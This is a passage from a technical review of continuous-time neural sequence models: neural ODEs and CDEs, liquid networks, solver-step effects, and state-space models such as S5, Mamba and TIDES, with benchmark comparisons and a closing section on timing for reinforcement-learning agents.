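The cell c stays constant between inputs, as in an ordinary LSTM, and only the hidden state h depends on the length of the gap. The gates use h, so the gap can influence what the cell stores later.

In this order, however, the length of a gap affects the cell one input late. After a 30-second silence, the cell stores the new reading exactly as it would after 2 seconds, because the solver runs only after the cell updates. *Comprehensive Review of Neural Differential Equations for Time Series Analysis* (2025) puts the solver first in its equations, which would remove the delay.

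The protection against vanishing signals is also limited. Lechner and Hasani showed that with a forget bias of 1, the error signal along the cell keeps about 73% of its strength per step at the start of training. Like Tallec and Ollivier, they recommend a higher bias for longer memories.

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies in Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* reports an experiment in which networks had to compute the exclusive-or of a stream of bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The networks received the bits either one by one or as events, where a run of four ones, for example, became a single 1 with a duration of 4. They needed the durations to compute the answer from events. Another experiment converted images of handwritten digits into events in the same way. In a third, the networks had to predict the motion of a simulated two-legged walker after 10% of the time steps had been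 removed.

| Model | Bits one by one | Bits as events | Digits as events | Walker, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE-RNN | 50.5% | 51.2% | 72.4% | 1.904 |
| LSTM with gap as input | 100% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 1.065 |
| GRU-D | 100% | 97.9% | 95.4% | 1.090 |
| ODE-LSTM | 100% | 98.9% | 95.7% | 0.883 |

The ODE-RNN did no better than guessing on the bits, even when they arrived at regular intervals, so irregular timing does not explain its failure. Much of the ODE-LSTM's advantage over it probably comes from the LSTM's memory. Comparing the ODE-LSTM with an LSTM that receives the time gap as an input better isolates what the differential equation adds. The ODE-LSTM's error on the walker task was 17% lower, but the two models were practically equal at recognizing people's activities from body sensors, with accuracies of 84.15% and 84.11%.

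Lechner and Hasani argue that if the gap is just another input, "we can only hope" the network will handle unfamiliar gaps. The worry is reasonable, but their results don't separate familiar gaps from unfamiliar ones. A learned f can also go wrong in a long gap if it carries the state into a region that never occurred in training.

### A path through the data

A neural ODE's starting state determines its entire solution, so data that arrive later cannot affect it. The ODE-RNN solves this with jumps. A neural controlled differential equation (neural CDE) instead draws a continuous path X(t) through the observations and lets the path drive the state. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, writes the equation as

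z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(z(s)) dX(s),

with slightly different symbols. Over a short interval, the state changes by f(z) times the change in X. If the path is flat, the state stops changing, unless time itself is one of the entries of X.

The smooth path between a reading at noon and another at 12:30 depends on both readings, so a model running on live data cannot compute it at 12:10. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neural CDEs with the default interpolation therefore cannot continue on their own without data. A different interpolation scheme allows live predictions but reduces the neural CDE to a generalized ODE-RNN. Neural CDEs are thus better suited to classifying a complete medical record than to monitoring a patient between readings.

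They are also slow on long records. *U-Former ODE* (2026) describes standard neural CDEs as inherently sequential, so a computer cannot process different parts of a record in parallel.

### Liquid networks and their closed form

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues introduced liquid time-constant networks in 2020. In these networks, the current state and input determine how quickly each unit changes:

dh/dt = −(1/τ + f(h, x)) h + f(h, x) A

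Here f is a network with positive outputs and A is a learned constant. At any moment, the unit's effective time constant is 1/(1/τ + f). If τ is 10 seconds, the time constant is 10 seconds when f is 0 and 2 seconds when f is 0.4 per second. A unit can therefore react quickly to a sudden change and slowly at other times, which a fixed decay rate does not allow. Its state stays within bounds because it always moves towards a value between 0 and A.

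A liquid network still needs a solver. The closed-form continuous-time network, which Hasani and colleagues developed later, replaces it with a single formula:

h(t) = σ(−f t) ⊙ g + (1 − σ(−f t)) ⊙ q

The networks f, g and q take the last state and the input, and t is the gap between observations. If f outputs 0.1 per second, g contributes 45% of the new state after 2 seconds and 4.7% after 30 seconds. The formula takes the same amount of computation for any gap.

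The drawback of this saving is that the closed-form update doesn't guarantee the same result when a gap is split in two. Solving a differential equation for 2 seconds and then for another 28 gives the same result as solving it for 30, apart from numerical error. With the closed-form update, an extra query in the middle of a gap can change the final state if the program saves the intermediate result.

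### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Joshi and Hauskrecht compared their model, GRUwE, with both models of Rubanova and colleagues. In predicting the next measurement for intensive-care patients, the ODE-RNN had an error of 0.770 and the Latent ODE 0.676, while the GRU that received the gap as an ordinary input had an error of 0.449. This reverses the 2019 ranking, which was based on data from the same source. However, the 2019 task was to fill in missing measurements, and Joshi and Hauskrecht were testing rivals to their own model.

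For weather stations, however, the Latent ODE's error was 0.007, about half of GRUwE's. The best model, ContiFormer, combines neural ODEs with the attention mechanism of transformers. Models that call a numerical solver took the longest to train.

Neural CDEs also ranked near the bottom of the 12 classifiers that Spinnato and Landi tested. The winner, ROCKET, was designed for regularly sampled data and does not use the irregular timing. All models ran with default settings, which probably favours general-purpose methods, since specialized neural networks did better after tuning on two medical datasets. In *Latent Laplace Diffusion for Irregular Multivariate Time Series* (2026), a neural CDE came seventh or eighth of nine models at three forecast lengths on one dataset.

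Neural ODE models vary widely in accuracy. On the biological dataset where LinODEnet's error was 0.084, Klötergens and colleagues measured an error of 1.067 for GRU-ODE-Bayes, which turns a GRU into a differential equation. LinODEnet ranked first on 25 of their 50 datasets, and GRU-ODE-Bayes on none. They did not test ODE-RNN, Latent ODE, ODE-LSTM or neural CDEs, so their results don't show how those models would rank on data that actually come from differential equations.

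The usual error score, mean squared error, may also hide how continuous-time models behave in long gaps. *Beyond MSE* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that it gives the most weight to periods with the most measurements. Suppose 90 of an hour's 100 measurements fall in the first ten minutes. Model A has a squared error of 0.1 in those ten minutes and 1.0 afterwards, while model B has a squared error of 0.3 throughout. Averaged over the measurements, A's error is 0.19 and B's is 0.30, so A scores better. Averaged over the hour, however, A's error is 0.85 and B's is still 0.30.

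Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing each error by the estimated density of measurements around it. In their tests on data with a known continuous or regular trajectory, the corrected score was closer to the true average over time. The correction still requires some measurements in every part of the interval, so it cannot score a forecast for a gap with no measurements.

### Who keeps track of the gap?

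A neural ODE has a state at every moment, but it can't sense how much time has passed. Its solver receives the times tₖ₋₁ and tₖ from the program that runs it, and the learned dynamics only change how the network uses the gap between them. If a faulty clock records a 30-second gap as 2 seconds, the ODE-RNN in the example above arrives at (0, 0.82) instead of (0, −0.05).

The state between inputs is also usually defined only mathematically. A program normally stores hₖ₋₁ and waits. When the next input arrives, the solver computes all 30 seconds of change at once, perhaps within a few milliseconds. If a user asks for a prediction during the gap, the solver computes the change up to that point in the same way. If neither happens, the computer never calculates the intermediate states.

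If a neural ODE is meant to raise an alarm after ten seconds of silence, its output could cross the alarm threshold at exactly ten seconds, but the alarm would not go off unless something ran the solver. The program could run the solver every tenth of a second, or it could solve the equation ahead of time, find when the output crosses the threshold, and set a timer. Both methods work, but both depend on the computer's clock for their timing.

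A state can also stop recording time even if the clock is accurate. If the state decays with a time constant of 10 seconds, 0.25% of its starting value remains after a minute and practically none after an hour, so the two intervals leave almost the same state. If the rest of the network cannot distinguish differences smaller than 1% of the starting value, the state is no longer useful as a timer after about 46 seconds. The same loss occurs in any model whose state settles, including a liquid network with a constant input.

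In Rubanova and colleagues' experiment with a falling robot, for example, the Latent ODE's state changed abruptly when the robot hit the ground and very little while it lay there. This is the right behaviour for predicting the robot's position, but such a state contains little information about how long the robot has been lying still.

The hidden state of a neural differential equation doesn't have to settle to a fixed value between observations. A unit with dh/dt = 0.01 rises steadily and could time an hour if nothing else in the network limits its range. A state that rotates without shrinking also keeps changing, but it repeats every cycle, so it can't distinguish times that are a whole number of cycles apart. Training is unlikely to produce such a timer if all the gaps in the data are short or the task doesn't depend on their length.

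### When smaller steps make the model worse

A solver only approximates the solution of a differential equation, and the approximation can be badly wrong if the steps are too large. In the example of the 8-second rotation, Euler steps of half a second would make the state grow about fivefold over 30 seconds, when it should shrink to 5% of its initial size. Smaller steps fix this if the equation is correct. But a neural ODE learns its equation through the solver, and training can adjust the weights to cancel the solver's errors.

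In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) showed this with an oscillator that moves around a circle. They trained models on points 0.1 time units apart, then ran them with other step sizes. The model trained with Euler's method was accurate at a step of 0.1 but much less accurate at larger and smaller steps. The error of the model trained with RK4 fell as the steps became smaller, then levelled off.

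The failure occurs because each Euler step follows the circle's tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. To match the data, training has to add a small inward pull that cancels this error. If the step is reduced to 0.01 after training, most of the outward error disappears but the pull remains. A model that fitted the training points perfectly would then lose about a quarter of its amplitude in every cycle.

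Krishnapriyan and colleagues turned this into a test. A model passes if its error stays about as low as it was at the training step size when the steps shrink towards zero. Models trained with Euler's method failed on two kinds of pendulum, a predator–prey system and a fluid flow, whereas RK4 models passed on all four. Passing shows that a model has learned some continuous dynamics, though not necessarily the true ones. The tests left out chaotic systems and those that need extremely small steps.

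In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) found the same dependence in neural ODEs that classify images and artificial data. Two different solutions of an equation dh/dt = f(h) cannot cross, but the computed paths did cross in a model trained with steps of 1/8. Such models became much less accurate when a more precise solver replaced the original one. The choice of solver no longer mattered below a critical step size, which varied between datasets and was larger for RK4 than for Euler's method.

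With the original solver, however, accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. A model that is not truly continuous can therefore work well as long as it runs the same way it did in training. For irregular data, the risk depends on how the solver divides the gap between observations. If it takes steps of 0.01 seconds, a longer gap only adds more steps. If it covers every gap in one step, the step size changes with the gap, and a network trained on 2-second gaps can't be expected to be accurate on 30-second gaps.

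Ott and colleagues propose checking for the problem during training. After every 50 training steps, their algorithm compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy under a more precise solver. If accuracy is significantly lower with the more precise solver, the algorithm reduces the step size. Otherwise, it cautiously increases the step size to save computation.

*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that, for any desired accuracy, there is a neural ODE that achieves it with any step size up to some maximum. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that network.

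Another remedy is to choose an equation with an exact solution. In the continuous recurrent unit of Schirmer and colleagues, the hidden state follows a linear equation with random noise, and ordinary neural networks translate between this state and the data. A formula gives the state's mean and uncertainty after a gap of any length, so the model needs no numerical solver and cannot learn to rely on a solver's errors. In Joshi and Hauskrecht's tests on data from intensive-care patients, the model was slightly less accurate than the ODE-RNN, with an error of 0.807.

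## Do state-space models keep physical time?

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose state follows a linear differential equation. Linear equations have exact solutions, so a program can update the state across a gap of any length in one calculation, without the numerical solver that most neural differential equations need. The model keeps physical time if the step size in that calculation is the time elapsed between inputs. S4 and S5, two early designs, can use the elapsed time. Mamba, the best-known later design, computes its step size from the input instead, so the elapsed time has no effect on the state. Some models published since 2024 use the elapsed time again.

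### From the equation to the update

Control engineers usually write the equation as x′ = Ax + Bu, with x for the state and u for the input. With h for the hidden state and x for the input, as in the earlier formulas, it becomes

dh/dt = A h + B x, y = C h + D x.

The matrix A determines how the state changes on its own, B determines how the input enters it, and C and D produce the output y. Most recent models use a diagonal A, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. Each entry of the state, called a mode, then follows its own equation, dh/dt = a h + b x. Three operations turn this into an update with step size Δ:

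1. Move a h to the left and multiply both sides by e^(−at). The left side is now the derivative of e^(−at)h.
2. Integrate over the step while holding x constant, which gives e^(−aΔ)h(Δ) − h(0) = b x (1 − e^(−aΔ))/a.
3. Multiply by e^(aΔ) to get h(Δ) = e^(aΔ)h(0) + b x (e^(aΔ) − 1)/a.

For the whole state, the update is

hₖ = exp(AΔ) hₖ₋₁ + A⁻¹(exp(AΔ) − I) B xₖ,

where I is the identity matrix. This discretization is known as a zero-order hold, because it holds the input constant during the step.

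A mode that decays at 0.01 per second has a = −0.01. If Δ is the true gap between inputs, the mode keeps e^(−0.01), or 99%, of its content after 1 second and e^(−0.6), or 55%, after 60 seconds.

A longer gap also gives the new input more weight. If b is 0.01, the input has a weight of 1% after a 1-second gap and 45% after a minute. This makes sense for a room's temperature, which was probably near the measured value for part of the gap, but less sense for a mouse click.

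A mode can also oscillate if a is complex. The real part of a then sets the rate of decay, and the imaginary part sets the frequency. An oscillating mode with almost no decay could keep following the tide between readings.

### Why S5 can take a new gap at every step

S4, introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), runs many small state-space models side by side, each with one input and one output. During training, it treats each model as a convolution, a weighted sum of past inputs in which the weight depends only on how many steps ago an input arrived. Computers can calculate such sums quickly, but the inputs have to be evenly spaced. S4 uses a learned constant as its step size.

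*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) replaced the many small models with a single larger one, S5, and the convolution with a parallel scan. The scan works because two linear updates combine into one. Multiplying by a₁ and adding b₁, then multiplying by a₂ and adding b₂, is the same as multiplying by a₂a₁ and adding a₂b₁ + b₂. A computer can therefore combine all neighbouring pairs of updates at once, then pairs of pairs, instead of working through the sequence in order. The factors may differ between steps, so the program can supply a different time gap for each one.

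S5 also learns a time scale for each mode and multiplies the gap between inputs by it. The scaled gap is still proportional to physical time, because the time scale doesn't depend on the input. For example, a time scale of 2 doubles the mode's rate of decay.

Smith and colleagues tested S5 on a simulated pendulum. The network received 50 noisy images, each 24 by 24 pixels, taken at irregular times over 100 units of time. For each image, it had to give the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle. No single image shows which way the pendulum is swinging or how fast, so the network had to combine several images with the time gaps between them.

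| Model | Mean squared error, in thousandths | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| mTAND, an attention-based model | 65.64 | 12.2 |
| Recurrent Kalman network | 8.43 | 1.9 |
| Recurrent Kalman network with gaps | 5.09 | 1.9 |
| ODE-RNN | 7.26 | 1.0 |
| Continuous recurrent unit, published result | 4.63 | 1.0 |
| Continuous recurrent unit, rerun | 3.94 | 1.0 |
| S5 | 3.41 | 86 |

S5's error was 13% lower than that of a rerun of the continuous recurrent unit, Schirmer and colleagues' linear model, and S5 ran 86 times as fast. The rerun is the fairest comparison because both errors are averages over twenty training runs. Giving the recurrent Kalman network the time gaps between inputs cut its error by 40%, so timing clearly mattered in this task.

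### Speech at half the sampling rate

If every gap between inputs changes by the same factor, a trained S4 or S5 only needs its step size multiplied by that factor. For example, going from 16,000 samples per second to 8,000 doubles the step size, so a mode that kept 99.4% of its content per sample now keeps 98.8%, which is the same decay per second.

Smith and colleagues trained S5 to recognize 35 spoken words from one-second recordings at 16,000 samples per second. They then removed every other sample, doubled the step size and tested the network without retraining it.

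| Model | Accuracy at 16,000 samples per second | Accuracy at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | 96.52% | 94.53% |
| Liquid-S4 | 96.78% | 90.00% |
| S4 | 96.08% | 91.32% |
| Convolutional network | 95.51% | 7.26% |

The convolutional network has no step size to adjust, and its accuracy fell close to the 3% expected from guessing. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* reports that S4 reached 96.3% accuracy on a ten-word version of the task at half the original rate.

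S5 may have lost two percentage points because the audio was degraded, rather than because it mishandled time. A recording at 8,000 samples per second cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 hertz, and simply discarding samples turns those frequencies into false lower ones. But a person or program still has to supply the ratio between the sampling rates, as with the LSTMs that imitate guitar amplifiers. A network that keeps its old step size at the new rate will treat each second as half a second.

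### Mamba's step size is a gate

With constant A, B and Δ, a state-space model treats every input the same way. This is a problem for text, where some words matter much more than others. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, demonstrated the problem with a copying task in which the items to remember appear at random positions among filler. A network with S4 layers copied 18.3% of the items correctly. "Selective" layers, in which B, C and the step size Δ depend on the input, raised this to 97.0%, and the full Mamba design scored 99.8%.

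Mamba computes its step size as

Δₖ = softplus(w xₖ + v), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z).

The weights w and v are learned, and softplus makes the result positive. For a mode with a = −1 and b = 1, the fraction of memory that survives a step is

e^(−Δₖ) = 1/(1 + e^z) = 1 − σ(z).

If g stands for σ(z), the update becomes hₖ = (1 − g)hₖ₋₁ + g xₖ. This is a gated recurrent update like the one Tallec and Ollivier derived from time warping, except that the gate depends only on the current input, not on the previous state. A large step size replaces the memory with the input. A step size near zero keeps the memory and ignores the input, which is useful for filler words such as "um".

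Gu and Dao also initialize Δ like a gate. They start the step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, which gives a mode with a = −1 a memory of 10 to 1,000 tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model processes. Chrono initialization spreads an LSTM's memory lengths in much the same way.

Suppose a token produces a step size of 0.01. A mode with a = −1 then keeps 99% of its content, whether the token arrives a second or an hour after the previous one. In a complete Mamba network, the step size can also reflect earlier tokens, because a short convolution and the layers below mix them into the layer's input. The time between tokens still has no effect, since none of these calculations takes it as input.

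For text, which usually has no timing, this is a sensible choice. Gu and Dao found that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Mamba also learned to recall which symbol had followed another in sequences of 256 symbols, then did so perfectly in sequences of more than a million. The longer sequences had more steps, but their length was not measured in physical time.

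### Giving Mamba the gap as an input

The obvious fix is to append the gap to the input, so that Δₖ = softplus(w xₖ + w′Δtₖ + v). For a mode with a = −1, the result is the forget gate with a plain time input discussed earlier, which can fit gaps like those in training and still be badly wrong at longer ones.

The formula above is also inaccurate when the correct rate of decay depends on the input. The exponent should then be the rate times the gap, but the formula combines the input and the gap in a sum, which can approximate the product over a limited range but may not match it elsewhere. Supplying the logarithm of the gap would help, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying, and softplus is close to an exponential when the step size is small.

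A uniform change in sampling rate is easier to handle, because the program can multiply all of Mamba's step sizes by one factor, as it does for S5. A single factor doesn't work if the gaps between inputs vary within a sequence.

### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which is designed for faster training. It gives all the modes in a group the same decay rate. The group's state then decays by a single factor at each step, and a computer can do most of the computation as large matrix multiplications. The central calculation runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's. As in Mamba, the step size comes from the input.

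Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, published in March 2026, improved the discretization. Although the Mamba paper describes a zero-order hold, the released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 uses a simpler rule that multiplies B xₖ by Δₖ. Mamba-3 instead mixes the inputs at the two ends of the step:

hₖ = e^(ΔₖAₖ)hₖ₋₁ + (1 − mₖ)Δₖe^(ΔₖAₖ)Bₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁ + mₖΔₖBₖxₖ

The network computes the mixing weight mₖ, between 0 and 1, from the current token. A weight of 1 gives Mamba-2's rule, and a weight of ½ gives the classical trapezoidal rule.

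A better discretization follows the differential equation more accurately over a step of size Δₖ. But if the token's content sets Δₖ to 0.01, the more accurate update still advances the state by 0.01, even if an hour has passed since the last input. Numerical accuracy wasn't the main aim either. The error shrinks with the cube of the step size, rather than the square, only if mₖ stays close to ½, and Lahoti and colleagues found that the model performed better without this restriction.

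Mamba-3 also has oscillating modes, but the input determines how far they turn. For example, a mode that rotates by 180 degrees for every 1 in a stream of bits records whether the number of 1s is odd. S5's modes rotate with elapsed time, so they would keep turning during a pause in the stream, whereas Mamba-3's would stay where they were. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3 almost perfectly solved arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

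Mamba-3 also improved language modelling. At 1.5 billion parameters, its basic version was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on average than the next best model, and a second version gained another 1.2 points. Several large language models now combine Mamba-2 or similar layers with attention, so the choice of step size affects widely used systems.

### STREAM and the return of timestamps

Event cameras are a natural test for a model that keeps physical time. Their typical time resolution is one microsecond, according to *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026), so the gaps between events carry detailed information about movement.

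Schöne and colleagues (2024), in *STREAM*, modified Mamba for such data by replacing its learned step size with

Δₖ = (tₖ − tₖ₋₁) × softplus(δ),

where δ is a learned constant. As in S5, the decay now depends on the true gap. B and C still depend on the input, so the network can vary what it stores and what it reads out, but not how quickly a mode fades.

Mamba multiplies each new input by the step size, so if two events occurred at the same moment, the gap would be zero and the second event would have no effect on the memory. STREAM also changes this, by computing the input's weight separately.

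STREAM was the first model to reach 100% accuracy on all 11 classes of a standard set of hand gestures recorded by an event camera, but that was its best result. In a direct comparison, STREAM averaged 99.2% validation accuracy and Mamba 98.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. On spoken words converted into events, STREAM scored 87.9% and Mamba 86.8%. This difference is more convincing because the dataset is much larger and the scores varied by only about 0.1 points.

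Schöne and colleagues also used STREAM to recognize objects from points on their surfaces, replacing the time gap with the distance between points along one axis. On the hardest version of one dataset, this raised the best accuracy from 82.48% to 85.32%. The update works equally well for metres and seconds, so it measures physical time only if the program supplies physical time.

### TIDES moves the adjustment to the decay rate

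TIDES, which Soydan, Bessa and colleagues (2026), in *TIDES*, introduced in May 2026, also uses the true gap as its step size, but lets the input change the rate of decay. Leaving out the oscillation, the surviving fraction of a mode is

e^(−r(x)Δt),

where r(x) is a positive rate that the network computes from the input. B and C depend on the input too. The frequency of oscillation doesn't, because changing it at every input would mean that a mode no longer represented one consistent rhythm.

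The table compares three models on two inputs, P and Q. In Mamba, with a = −1, P produces a step size of 0.01 and Q produces a step size of 0.1. In TIDES, P produces a decay rate of 0.01 per second and Q produces a rate of 0.1 per second. S5 always decays at 0.01 per second.

| Model | P, 1-second gap | P, 60-second gap | Q, 1-second gap | Q, 60-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 99% | 55% | 99% | 55% |
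| Mamba | 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| TIDES | 99% | 55% | 90% | 0.2% |

For a purely decaying mode, it makes no difference whether the adjustment applies to the rate or to the step size, because A affects Mamba's decay only through its product with Δ, as Gu and Dao observed. A model could multiply Mamba's learned Δ by the true gap, and such a mode would behave just as it does in TIDES. The gap must multiply the exponent in either case. For an oscillating mode the placement does matter, because scaling the step size would change the frequency as well as the decay.

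### The Fading Flash test

Soydan and colleagues designed a small task that requires a model to adapt to its input and handle unfamiliar time gaps. A row of 40 detectors receives two to four flashes of light, and each flash produces a glow that fades as it passes along the row. The row has two or three zones in which the glow fades at different rates (1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 per unit of time). Given the flashes, the zones and the time Δt between adjacent positions, the model must predict the glow at every position.

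In training, Δt was between 0.5 and 1.5. The tests used ten values from 0.1 to 2.0.

- S5's error stayed about the same at every gap, but it was high throughout. S5 can run several decays at once, but its fixed output weights can't switch between them when the zone changes.
- A simplified Mamba, with Δt as an extra input, learned the zones and did well within the training range. Its error rose sharply outside it.
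- TIDES did well at both familiar and unfamiliar gaps.

At a gap of 0.1, the error was 6.56% for TIDES, 141% for Mamba-3 and 154% for Mamba-2. Both Mamba models did worse than a model that always predicted the average glow, which would have an error of about 100%.

A calculation for a single mode shows how this can happen. Suppose a softplus step size is exactly right at gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 in the slowest zone. At a gap of 0.1, it is 0.29 instead of 0.1. The mode then keeps 75% of its value per position instead of 90%, so after ten positions 6% remains instead of 37%.

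The test suits TIDES unusually well, because the simulated glow follows the same equation as the model's memory. Soydan and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't evidence of an advantage on real data. They also used only one random seed. They kept the gap constant within each sequence, so the task tests unfamiliar gaps but not uneven ones.

### Nine-tenths of the measurements removed

In a second experiment, the models classified real recordings of worms' movements. For training, a random half of the time points were removed, which left uneven gaps. In the tests, between 10% and 90% of the points were missing. With 90% missing, the average gap is five times as long as in training. S5 and the versions of TIDES used the gap lengths in their updates, while the Mamba models received them as an extra input.

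| Model | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 41.9% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Mamba | 75.2% | 77.1% | 41.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 74.3% | 76.2% | 45.7% |
| Mamba-3 | 73.3% | 75.2% | 56.2% |
| TIDES with fixed decay rates | 69.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| TIDES | 75.2% | 74.3% | 71.4% |

The version of TIDES with fixed decay rates closely resembles STREAM. It was almost as robust as the full model when the gaps grew, so the robustness seems to come from using the true gap in the update. Letting the input control the decay added about five percentage points of accuracy on average. In STREAM, variants that also adjusted the time scale with a learned transformation did no better than the simpler version, scoring 87.8% or 87.9% on the spoken words. The benefit of content-dependent decay may therefore depend on the task.

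At the rate used in training, all three Mamba models were slightly more accurate than TIDES, although each figure is an average of only three runs. S5's identical scores suggest that this small, single-layer version had learned very little. A larger S5 reached 81.1% on the complete recordings, so the result doesn't mean S5 is generally unsuitable for this kind of data.

### Where TIDES wins and where it doesn't

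Soydan and colleagues also tested TIDES on eight datasets whose irregular timing comes from the measurements themselves, and compared it with a strong published model on each.

| Dataset | TIDES | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| MACHO (variable stars) | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| ASAS-SN (variable stars) | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| TimeSen2Crop (satellite images of crops) | 89.80% | 88.70% |
| EuroCropsML (satellite images of crops) | 80.26% | 79.14% |
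| SHD (speech as events) | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| SSC (speech as events) | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| DVS128 (gestures from an event camera) | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| USHCN (weather stations, squared error) | 0.147 | 0.159 |

TIDES did worse than the comparison model on ASAS-SN and the gestures, and the difference on MACHO is smaller than its uncertainty. Its clearest gains, on crops and weather, are modest. The comparison model for the two speech datasets and the gestures is another state-space model that uses true time gaps, which may explain why those scores are so close.

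On the 50 biological datasets of Klötergens and colleagues, TIDES had an average rank of 2.40, compared with 2.62 for LinODEnet, the previous leader. Each came first on 16 datasets, and the difference in average rank isn't statistically significant. TIDES also clearly failed on some datasets. On one, its error was 1.026, compared with 0.619 for a constant forecast for each variable.

TIDES had the highest average accuracy on six standard classification datasets, at 66.1%, followed by Mamba-3 at 64.7%. TIDES came first on only two of the datasets, and S5 beat it on two. The results show that TIDES can compete at ordinary classification, but they don't test how it handles time, because the measurements in these datasets are evenly spaced.

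### A memory that advances without events

*EventSSM* (Macaulay, Ghosh and Hadfield, 2026) uses physical decay in a network that estimates distances from an event camera. The network divides about 50 milliseconds of events into six packets of equal length. Its memory is a map with 64 numbers for each pixel. For every packet, the network shifts the map to follow motion in the image, multiplies it by e^(−rΔt), and adds new content only at pixels where events occurred. The rates r are learned, starting from a time constant of 0.1 seconds.

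A packet without any events still shifts and fades the memory by the correct amount for its duration. The memory is therefore updated for elapsed time even during silence, whereas an update triggered by individual events has to wait for the next event. This works because the program keeps delivering packets at set times, even empty ones, which play the same role as the blank inputs that let an ordinary recurrent network count through a pause.

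Only the decay is unaffected by how the program divides time into packets. The shift and the new content depend on which events share a packet, so two short packets can leave the memory in a different state from one long packet covering the same time.

Macaulay and colleagues tested the timed decay by replacing it with a learned constant for each update. The average error rose by 1.8% in daylight and 2.5% at night. All the packets had the same duration, so both versions could represent the same decay, and the increase doesn't show that the model keeps physical time. They attribute the difference to how the network learns the decay. Removing the decay made no clear difference, probably because the memory restarted every 50 milliseconds and had little time to become outdated.

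### How much of the trade-off remains

S5 accounts for the physical time between inputs, but its decay rates are the same whatever the input. Mamba adjusts its decay to the input, but the time gap has no effect unless it is supplied as a number, which the model must then learn to interpret. TIDES combines both in its decay formula by using the input to set the rate and multiplying that rate by the gap, though some limits remain.

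Sudden forgetting is harder for TIDES than for Mamba. When a new document or a new patient's record begins, Mamba can clear its memory with one large step size, however short the gap between inputs. In TIDES, the amount of forgetting always depends on the gap. Clearing 99% of a mode in one millisecond would require a decay rate of about 4,600 per second, and if two inputs have the same timestamp, no finite rate clears anything. Other layers might learn to ignore the old content, but it would still be in the memory.

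The formula also guarantees only the decay. The layers that turn the state into an answer are learned, and a very long gap can produce a state unlike any that occurred in training. Soydan and colleagues list forecasting far beyond the training range as an open question.

They haven't tested TIDES on language either, where Mamba's design has been most successful. There is some reason to expect it could work. Gu and Dao guessed that making A, rather than the step size, depend on the input would perform similarly. Lahoti and colleagues found little difference when both depended on the input, but their experiment doesn't show what happens when the step size is set to the true time between inputs.

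## What changes when an agent acts in a world that does not wait?

Most of the models described so far make predictions from recorded data, where it doesn't matter how long the computer takes to answer. An agent also chooses actions, and the world keeps changing while it waits for input and while it computes. A continuous-time hidden state can account for the gap before an input, but it can't start an action when no input arrives, and it doesn't speed up a slow computation.

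### An environment that pauses

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The standard formulation divides the agent's interaction with its environment into turns. At each turn, the agent receives the environment's state s and chooses an action a. The environment then gives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Simulators usually implement a turn as a function that the agent's program calls, and nothing in the simulated world changes between calls. An agent that needs an hour per action can therefore score as well as one that needs a millisecond.

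*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) calls this pause unrealistic. It removes the pause by specifying a "default behavior", which is what happens whenever the agent has no action ready. Every real system has one, whether or not its designers chose it. In a video game, the default might be to press no button, while a robot arm might hold still or continue with its last command.

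Once the environment stops waiting, an agent has three separate timing problems:

- It has to know how long it has been since the last input.
- It has to act during a silence, when no input triggers an update.
- It has to allow for the time its own computation takes, because the world changes between the input and the action.

Solving one of these doesn't solve the others. A drone with perfectly accurate timestamps can still fly into a wall if its camera fails.

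### A robot that needs 200 milliseconds

Suppose a robot needs 200 milliseconds to choose an action, and its camera takes a picture every 50 milliseconds. A cup on a conveyor belt moves at 20 centimetres per second. The robot starts computing with the picture from time 0 and acts at 200 milliseconds. By then the cup has moved 4 centimetres, and the robot has not used the pictures from 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds. It starts its next computation with the picture from 200 milliseconds.

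If the robot's recurrent network learned from pictures 50 milliseconds apart but now receives them 200 milliseconds apart, it will misjudge the cup's speed. The cup moves 4 centimetres between pictures, which would mean 80 centimetres per second at the training interval, but its true speed is 20. A network that also receives the length of the gap can work out the true speed. A continuous-time hidden state solves this part of the problem, and so can a plain timestamp.

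Even with the right speed, the robot will reach 4 centimetres behind the cup if it aims at the position in the picture. A continuous-time model can also help if the program supplies the expected delay. The solver can carry the state forward another 200 milliseconds, and the robot can aim at the predicted position. But if the computation takes 300 milliseconds instead of 200, the robot will miss by 2 centimetres. If somebody lifts the cup off the belt after 100 milliseconds, no forecast from the first picture will be right.

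The robot could also organize its computation differently.

| Method | Actions per second | Age of the picture when the action starts |
|---|---|---|
| One computation at a time, one action each | 5 | 200 ms |
| Four computations, started 50 ms apart | 20 | 200 ms |
| One computation at a time, four actions each | 20 | 200 to 350 ms |
| One computation at a time, four times as fast | 20 | 50 ms |

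Acting more often and acting on newer information are different improvements. Only a faster computation achieves both.

### World models that take the step length as an input

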